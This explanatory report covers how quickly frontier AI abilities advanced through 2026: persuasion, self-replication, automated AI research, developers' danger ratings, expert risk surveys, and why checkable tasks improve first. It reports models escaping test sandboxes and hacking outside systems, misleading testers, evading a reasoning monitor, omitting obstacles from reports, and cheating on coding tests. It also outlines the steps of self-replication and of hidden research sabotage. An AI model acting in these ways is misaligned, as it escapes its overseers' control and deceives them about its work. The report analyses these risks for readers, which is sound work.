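Persuasion was not especially early compared with other specialised abilities. Models overtook biologists on AISI's written questions in early 2024. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that early AI systems could not match the rhetoric of the professional debaters they faced. In their own experiments, which began in October 2025, AI beat elite debaters. Models may have been ahead some months earlier, since the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, against 8.3 for the debaters in the later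 experiment, although the two studies used different issues. Even March 2025 is about a year after models overtook the biologists.

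## How close are systems to copying themselves and doing AI research?

Self-replication and AI research are different skills, but each could increase the number or power of AI systems without anyone deciding that it should. A model that copied itself onto other computers would be hard to switch off, because shutting down one copy would leave the others running. A model that did AI research by itself could build a more capable successor, perhaps faster than its developers could test it. AISI groups both under "autonomy skills".

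Self-replication and AI research could also make each other easier. A self-replicating model would need to be good at obtaining computing power, and AI research takes a great deal of it. A company that hands its research to AI agents also has to give them access to valuable code and computers. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI warned that research agents might have opportunities to obtain login credentials or model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and a powerful enough computer can run a copy of the model.

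Far more evidence exists on whether AI systems can do AI research than on whether they can copy themselves. OpenAI reports that agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. There is little sign that they could run a research programme. AISI's published results on self-replication cover only models released by October 2025.

### Self-replication

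To copy itself without help, a model would have to get its own weights, get access to a computer powerful enough to run them, install the copy and keep it running after someone noticed it. AISI tests simplified versions of self-replication tasks in controlled settings. Models succeeded about 5% of the time in 2023 and about 60% in 2025.

A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks has a lower chance of complete self-replication, because it must succeed at every step. If there were four steps and the model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. With a 5% chance at each, it would have done so about once in 160,000 attempts. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how a model can improve enormously at self-replication as a whole and still usually fail.

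Self-copying is also harder outside a test. A cloud provider may check who its customers are, and a security team may notice a very large file leaving the company's network. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in the real world, and it had no evidence that any model had spontaneously tried to copy itself.

Events in 2026 made this less reassuring. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped their test environments several other times and broken into outside systems. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists Australia's public health insurance system, a package service for the Ruby programming language and a German coding forum among the targets. To copy itself, a model would need to take much the same steps, escaping its environment and then getting into someone else's computer.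 But Engadget's list includes no case of a model copying itself.

The leading models are also so large that they need expensive specialised chips, so a copy on a hacked laptop would be useless. Open-weight models could copy themselves more easily, because they would not have to steal their weights, which are already public, and the smaller ones run on cheaper machines. The best open-weight model AISI tested was only months behind the closed models in hacking. The first AI system to spread by itself outside a test may therefore be a fairly ordinary open model that a person set loose on purpose, although nobody has good enough data to say how likely that is.

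### OpenAI's tests of research skill

In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement but not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports. The company used five tests, which thezvi quotes from its safety report:

| Test | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Work out why one of OpenAI's own experiments failed, from its code and logs |
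| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model at one task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from a machine-learning competition's data, then make predictions about examples it has not seen |

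The results were mixed. Thezvi called Astra's improvement on NanoGPT "a huge jump" and took it as a sign of how quickly AI can go from little help on a task to very helpful. Other scores fell, and he wished OpenAI had been more curious about why. A lower score could come from chance, a change in how the model uses its budget, or a real loss of skill, and only the last would mean the model had become a worse researcher. He thought the tests were too limited to give a great picture by themselves, but good enough when combined with the staff's experience of using the model.

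The programs in the KernelGen test are called kernels. A chip runs the same kernels repeatedly while it trains a model, so a faster kernel shortens every training run that uses it. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) calls writing kernels a concrete bottleneck in AI development, where automation could bring significant speed-ups. Writing kernels also suits AI agents, because a computer can check whether the output is right and measure how long the calculation took.

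Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a public contest similar to the NanoGPT test. For two weeks, the company let two programming agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, try to beat the human record for the fewest steps needed to train a small model to a set level of accuracy. The agents could change only the optimiser, which is the method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and some related settings. Opus got the best result, with 2,930 steps against the human record of 2,990.

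That is a 2% improvement, and it took the agents about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. They did this in a fortnight, which is an advantage over human researchers, who would struggle even to keep track of that many experiments. But finding a slightly better setting by trying thousands of variations doesn't show that an agent can invent a new method.

The search was practical only because each run was small, averaging about an hour and a half on one chip. Nobody could try 10,000 variations on a leading model, which needs thousands of chips for far longer. Researchers therefore have to guess which changes will still help at that scale, and the contest did not test whether agents can guess well.

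OpenAI has changed its published tests of AI research too often for them to show a trend, whereas AISI's hacking tests provide a record of almost three years. OpenAI's December 2025 safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex listed four tests of self-improvement, two of which have close counterparts in the November 2026 list. OpenAI has revised the one based on machine-learning competitions, and Internal Research Debugging resembles the older OpenAI-Proof Q&A, in which models also had to diagnose problems from the company's own research.

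All five current tests also give the model a problem and a definition of success. Choosing a problem worth solving is a large part of a researcher's job, and models have done badly when testers left more of that choice to them, as METR found when it had models design new tests of AI.

### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

Tests are not the only evidence, since OpenAI also measures how its own researchers use agents. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company estimated how often agents completed real research tasks without help:

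| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these rates into rough time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the rate on software tests. But these horizons are much shorter than the one METR measured on its own tasks in the spring, which was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Real research tasks seem to be much harder for agents than test tasks of the same length, perhaps because research tasks are less clearly specified.

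At 80% success, the same formula gives hardly any growth between March and October. This fits Naam's finding that the 80% horizon of OpenAI's models has grown slowly. But this half of the calculation is less reliable, because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of about 15 minutes.

Changes in what researchers delegate may also explain part of the improvement, OpenAI cautioned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the model's improvement.

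Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI found that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The last figure is surprising because coding is supposed to be what models do best. It may be low because this code has to fit into a large existing system, where a mistake in one place can cause a failure elsewhere.

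Researchers are using agents a great deal. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, 62% more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, more than double the month before. Infobae adds that researchers' agents each day did the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher, 11 times as much as in May. These figures measure how much work agents attempt, so work on a bad idea raises them as much as work that leads to a discovery.

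OpenAI's surveys come closer to measuring how useful the agents are. In one, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. That is very close to the wording of OpenAI's High level for self-improvement. In another, researchers said what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that agents have become more than a convenience.

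Infobae also reports who came up with the main ideas behind OpenAI's recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea, and models only helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

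Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Some staff complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close checking before anyone builds on it. But one had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer.

### Has AI research become much faster?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used Claude itself to make the ratings behind this figure.

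Even an accurate figure of 26% would not mean that research had become much faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 26% of the work took no time, research would become only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to eliminate half of the total time. This calculation is crude because it treats a share of the work as a share of the time. It also omits the time Claude saves on work it doesn't lead, which would raise the result, and the time people spend checking Claude's work, which would lower it. Still, it helps explain how Anthropic could report such a rapid rise in automation in the same month as a safety report that found no sustained doubling in the pace of research.

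Outside researchers have found that agents are better at engineering than at research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly. Authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but these authors knew the questions better than any other judge could. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail.

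Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

How much faster research becomes depends largely on what limits it. If the main limit is engineering, agents that complete nearly half of the shorter tasks should already help a great deal, and further gains should quickly speed up research. If the limit is computing power, a thousand extra agents will mostly compete for the same chips. In OpenAI's survey, researchers would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power to keep their agents, so they seem to regard computing power as scarcer. This is weak evidence that research will accelerate more slowly than the agents' success rates suggest, at least until agents become much better at choosing which experiments to run.

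The best available evidence for rapid automation is developers' own figures. Developers may want their models to seem close to improving themselves when they are raising money, but far from it when they face regulation. OpenAI argues that AI companies should have to track and publish such measurements. This would make the figures easier to compare, but outsiders would still need access to the companies' data to check them.

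### Can researchers trust what agents report?

An agent could influence the next model by doing only part of the research. Thezvi quotes a scenario from OpenAI's safety report in which a model corrupts research that later decisions rely on. It might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, introduce security flaws into research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but any that got past both automatic checks and human reviewers could weaken the safety measures on future models.

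OpenAI has measured both its models' ability to deceive and their tendency to do so. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that read its reasoning, and it was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. According to Engadget, OpenAI cancelled the release of the version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it was more deceptive than earlier models in internal tests and misled testers about what it had and hadn't done.

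## Which danger thresholds were crossed first, and which dangers are judged worst?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, biology was the first danger to reach a warning level, in mid-2025. Hacking was the first to reach OpenAI's highest level, in September 2026, and biology had not reached it by the end of November. These dates don't show which danger would do the most harm. Experts' rankings of severity depend heavily on how a survey groups the dangers.

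### Threshold decisions since 2025

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which none of its earlier models had needed. Its testers had found that Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer.

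Most of the later decisions in the table come from the developers' own documents, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its safety report for GPT-6 Astra (2026). Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* covered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security teams, and thezvi reviewed Anthropic's November decisions. Anthropic's label CB-1 means that a model can help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 means that it can help make new ones. Google DeepMind's "alert" is an early warning that a model may be nearing a critical capability level.

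| Date | Developer | Model | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections, because of biology |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hacking: alert, but below the critical level |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry: High |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Biological and similar weapons: alert, but below the critical level |
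| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking: High |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | Hacking and biology: High. Self-improvement: below High |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, before release | Hacking: "cannot rule out" Critical |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking: Critical. Biology: High |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Hacking: raised from High to Critical |
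| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2, the upper hacking tier and the AI research threshold not reached |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Expected future models | AI research threshold reached |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Self-improvement: High. Hacking: Critical. Biology: High |

OpenAI's models reached the High threshold in hacking about seven months after they reached it in biology, and reached Critical in hacking about seven months later. By then, they had been at High in biology for over a year. OpenAI is now studying four scenarios in detail to prepare for a model that is Critical in biology. Thezvi doubts that the current models are Critical in biology, but he is not confident about this.

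In 2025, Google DeepMind's alert for hacking came before its alert for biological weapons, but only by a couple of months. Biology came first at the other two companies.

AI research came last at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally released* model at High for self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. Persuasion is missing from OpenAI's rows because the company no longer rates it.

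### How comparable are the levels?

Some of these dates record when a company stopped being sure that a model was safe, which may be well before the model became dangerous. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High although it had no definite evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. It took the same approach with Astra when it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating within four weeks.

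The early rating for biology now has less support, because the laboratory trial with novices that summer found no significant benefit from AI. However, Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* describes a Wall Street Journal report that some users got past GPT-5's safeguards when asking about biological weapons and poisons, and received step-by-step answers that someone with high-school biology could understand. But understanding instructions is much easier than carrying them out, so the early rating is better evidence of caution than of an early capability.

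Some levels are also harder to reach than others. OpenAI rates a model Critical in hacking if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack. Anthropic's upper tier requires a model to run hacking operations completely by itself, "with novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence". That is harder to reach because a model must meet all of these conditions, while OpenAI requires only one of two.

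This may explain why the two companies rate similar models so differently. Epoch AI's index puts Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2, about level with GPT-6.2 Astra in general ability. Yet OpenAI rates its model Critical in hacking, while Anthropic says its own has not reached the upper tier. Mythos 5.2 could also be worse than Astra at hacking, since a general index can't show which model is better at a specific skill. But the large difference in danger suggested by the ratings might come mostly from the wording.

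The companies' levels are more alike for biology. Both have a lower level for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons, and both judge that their best models have reached the lower level but not the higher one.

For AI research, Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the company's research progress, which probably falls somewhere between OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

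Anthropic's decision on that threshold was the most disputed in the table. In its safety report on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that using the model had not doubled the company's progress. Thezvi objected that the central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 repeated calculations gave 2 or more. A few days earlier, METR had estimated a speed-up of about 1.9, possibly as high as 3, for a newer internal model. Anthropic therefore could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold. In May 2025, it had applied stronger protections because of the same uncertainty about biology.

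The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned stock-market listing to say that it had met the threshold. In an earlier version, it had said only that it might soon do so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build, so the November date reflects a forecast.

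Thezvi thinks the current model already meets the threshold. He also finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened Mythos 5.2 to keep it below the threshold, since METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research. This is speculation, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for releasing a different version.

In every row of the table, the company rated its own model. A high rating brings tighter security and fewer customers for the most powerful version, so companies have a reason to rate their models too low. Outsiders provide a partial check. For example, AISI's results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra.

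But outsiders depend on the companies for access. METR's November review of Anthropic used the company's own data, and Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown rivals how to go faster, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

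The companies can also change the levels. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, the level below. According to Obsolete, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it had described in general terms what would require ASL-4 but had not published the detailed warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the 2026 version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes.

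### What experts fear most

In July 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland published a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds to clarify where they agree and disagree (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*).

The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. They did this for a world in which companies and governments carry on as they are, and again for one in which they take cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage to civilisation. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* lists the figures without precautions, and Burnham gives those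 with them:

| Risk | No change | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI that has dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and other mass harm | 21% | 12% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | Below 10% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Below 10% |

The survey can't show whether experts fear biological threats or hacking more, because the second risk includes both. The first risk also includes hacking and weapons development, along with deception and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, so an expert who worried only about engineered viruses could have given both risks a high number.

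A catastrophe in this survey also doesn't have to kill anyone. A cyberattack that cost banks $101 billion and injured nobody would count. The chance of millions of deaths must therefore be lower than the chance of a catastrophe, perhaps much lower, but Axios presented the results as a one-in-five chance of harm that could kill millions.

The experts' ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than their percentages, which are hard to take literally. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if no precautions are taken. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but few of the experts can have meant anything close to that. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, said the aim was to identify what deserves attention now, not to predict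 what will happen.

The order can also change with the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how much concern various outcomes deserved. For false information, such as deepfakes, 86% said substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any outcome. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% did. The MIT experts ranked false information last of their five leading risks. Deepfakes, unlike engineered pandemics, were already common in 2023, so people asked about concern may have given more weight to likelihood, while a question about catastrophe makes them think about scale.

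Companies' own assessments are harder to interpret. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against its intentions as "very low". In September it raised the rating to "low" because models' behaviour in hacking tests had made the company less certain. It is unclear whether "low" means a higher or lower risk than the survey's 12%.

### Why the first danger need not be the worst

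A threshold date shows when a capability became worrying. The expected harm from that capability depends on how likely the harm is, how large it would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how easily people could defend against it.

Likelihood and severity can rank dangers differently. Suppose, for illustration, that a major cyberattack has a 20% chance of happening next year and would cost $10 billion, while an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance and would cost $10 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion for the attack and $100 billion for the pandemic. If the pandemic's chance is only one in 10,000, its expected cost falls to $1 billion, and the attack is the worse danger by this measure. No one can measure such small probabilities well, so sensible people can disagree about the ranking even if they agree on every model's test results.

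How likely a model is to cause harm by itself also depends on how it tends to behave, which can improve while its abilities grow. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened test environment and gave them over 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the environment in 39% of the tasks, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from that suspicion.

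People can undo much of the damage from hacking, but they can't recall a contagious virus once it has been released. A hospital, for example, can restore its records from a backup. Some harm from hacking is also permanent, such as the death of a patient while the records were unavailable or the theft of a company's secrets.

The defences work at different speeds too. A software company can sometimes send out a fix within hours, while a new vaccine takes months to develop, make and distribute. The most direct defence against AI research that moves too fast is to stop or slow it, which a company can do in a day but may be reluctant to do alone.

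Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, described six weeks as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The pressure to keep up is also why the MIT survey includes competition as a risk. Slattery called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", since a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to cut corners on safety.

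### Biology, AI research or hacking?

Biology is arguably the worst danger if scale matters most, because a contagious virus spreads without further effort from the person who released it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said of Claude Opus 4 that a user could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. The World Health Organization has estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million additional deaths in 2020 and 2021, far more than any cyberattack has caused.

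The main argument against ranking biology first is that AI may add little to the chance of a biological attack. Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on tasks that included work with bacteriophages. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

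These results support Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached CB-2. Thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not said what score would have changed it. Without such a number, models could reach CB-2 through a series of small improvements without anyone deciding that they had.

The people who worry most about AI doing AI research think it could make the other dangers worse. If AI doubled the pace of AI development, better hacking and better biology would both arrive sooner, and there would be half as much time to prepare for each. Anthropic warns investors that near-future models could automate much of AI development and then advance in ways that make oversight harder, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The company also says it may not notice a large acceleration until after it has happened. Companies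 list even remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. Amodei has also asked for laws that would limit how far companies, including his own, can use AI to build more capable AI, which is stronger evidence.

AI research does not kill anyone directly, though. For it to lead to a catastrophe, the acceleration would have to continue despite limited computing power, the resulting models would have to be dangerous, and safeguards would have to fall behind. Each step is plausible, but nobody has good evidence for the whole sequence. AI research deserves a high rank among the dangers mostly because a mistake could be impossible to correct once the process was moving faster than people could follow.

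Hacking is the most urgent of the three dangers, even if it is not the worst. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high-severity. With the model's help, they also built working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, which runs much of the internet; 588 of those flaws were new. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved users because of the risk. Two weeks later it put models with comparable abilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, which advised banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as defenders.

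That advice is prudent, but the public can get less than it implies. OpenAI planned to give only a small, separately approved group a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests. The ordinary version still refuses many such requests. Its refusals are not completely reliable, because OpenAI found before release that the new models were easier to jailbreak than their predecessor and only partly fixed the problem.

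Defenders also have an opportunity in hacking that they lack in the other two fields, because every flaw they fix is one fewer for an attacker to use. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox, though Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's results there. Fixing flaws is only useful before attackers get the same abilities. Open models are months behind the best closed ones, so someone who thinks a pandemic would be far worse than any cyberattack could still sensibly spend the next few months fixing software.

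## Why do some abilities advance before others?

By late 2026, models could prove theorems and break into protected networks, but they still struggled with ordinary office work. The most popular explanation is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check its work. This explains much of the progress since late 2024, but not the earlier progress in image generation, fluent prose and written knowledge of biology.

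### Training with automatic checks

Developers first train a language model to imitate people by having it predict the next word in an enormous number of documents. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training encourages the attempts that score well. A score that comes from an automatic check instead of a person's judgement is called a verifiable reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says such checks exist for mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games.

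Suppose the task is to fix a fault in a program:

1. The model writes 16 different fixes.
2. A computer runs each fix through a set of tests. Four pass and score 1, and twelve fail and score 0.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average, which is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above average, and each failure is 0.25 below.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the successful attempts become more likely and the failures less likely.
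5. It repeats the process with thousands of other tasks.

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Practice therefore works only on tasks the model can already do some of the time.

Developers usually also limit how far the model can move from its starting point:

training goal = average score − β × drift from the original model

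A larger β keeps the model's output closer to what it was before, which limits how much it can change to raise the score.

The check can be imperfect, but according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it must be reliable enough that a higher score means better work on the real task. A checker may reject a correct mathematical answer because of its format, or accept a faulty program because the tests were too weak. The second mistake is worse, because training then reinforces whatever passed the tests. This may be one reason METR has found so much cheating on coding tasks.

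### A captured flag and a short story

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions for a good check. A capture-the-flag contest, where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text, meets most of them, while a short story meets very few.

| Condition | Captured flag | Short story |
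|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | The text matches or it doesn't | General readers hardly agree |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Reading takes minutes |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes, on many computers | Only with many readers |
| The score closely follows quality | Usually, unless the model cheats | Taste, mood and length all affect it |
| Solutions are easy to rank | Pass or fail, but repeated attempts give a success rate | Readers can rank stories, but in different orders |

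Some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do, but Wei points out that verifying every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Developers can make checking easier by preparing an answer key or thorough software tests in advance, but nobody can write an answer key for fiction.

The timing of recent progress fits Wei's argument. Time horizons in software and hacking have grown faster since 2024, and developers introduced reasoning models late that year. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write, credits verifiable rewards with breakthroughs in mathematics and programming. But developers also used more computing power and better data in those years, so the timing doesn't show how much each change contributed.

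Comparing skills within one field is a better test, because the data and the demand are more alike. In hacking, a computer can confirm that an attack worked, but it can't easily confirm that a command is safe to run on somebody's network. XBOW's experts found Claude Mythos Preview good or excellent at finding flaws and mediocre at judging whether commands were safe, as Wei's argument predicts. The results in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fit that argument less well. Professionals reviewed 198 of the model's reports on software flaws and agreed exactly with its severity ratings 89% of the time, so the model was not bad at every kind of judgement.

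### Fifty cheap attempts

An unreliable model can still succeed if it can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

Carlini and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, took this approach with OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They ran Mythos Preview on it about a thousand times for less than $20,000. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over the network. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

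Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognise a success. The researchers mostly looked for memory errors, which a standard tool detects very reliably. All 112 flaws they reported in Firefox using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real. If a checker wrongly accepted one failed attempt in ten, fifty attempts with a 5% success rate would produce two or three real successes and about five false ones, so most of the accepted results would be wrong.

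The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose a model can never do half the tasks in a test and succeeds 10% of the time on each of the others. Its average success rate is 5%, but with 50 attempts at each task it would solve only about half the tasks. Real tests seem to be partly like this, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's medium-length tasks.

Repeated attempts can also succeed in biology. In the bacteriophage project, about 5% of the synthesised genomes worked, but each attempt needed DNA and laboratory work. If an experiment takes two weeks and a laboratory can run only one at a time, 50 attempts will take almost two years. A novel might take eight hours to read, so one person would need ten working weeks to judge 50.

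Being able to make many attempts matters even more in training, where the model has to practise on thousands of tasks. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named three requirements for practice: the model can start again, it can make many attempts, and an automatic process can reward each one. Hacking a simulated network meets all three. Laboratory experiments usually don't allow many attempts, and an automatic process can't reward each attempt at writing a novel.

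### Did hacking skill come from coding?

Models may have learned to hack mostly by becoming better programmers, rather than because developers trained them to hack. OpenAI's results from 2025 favour this explanation. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reported that general improvements "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity".

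OpenAI released its first model "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities" in February 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). The score had therefore nearly tripled before OpenAI trained a model specifically to find vulnerabilities, although earlier training could have included other security exercises.

Direct training may have added to the gains. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, rose only from 56.4% to 56.8%. If all its hacking skill came from software engineering, both scores should have risen noticeably. However, it also gained 13 points on a test of working from a computer's command line, which is useful for hacking. The capture-the-flag scores don't continue the 2025 series. GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower than its predecessor's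 76%, probably because OpenAI had changed the test or its set-up.

The cause of Mythos Preview's larger jump is disputed. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Carlini and colleagues wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", and attributed the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

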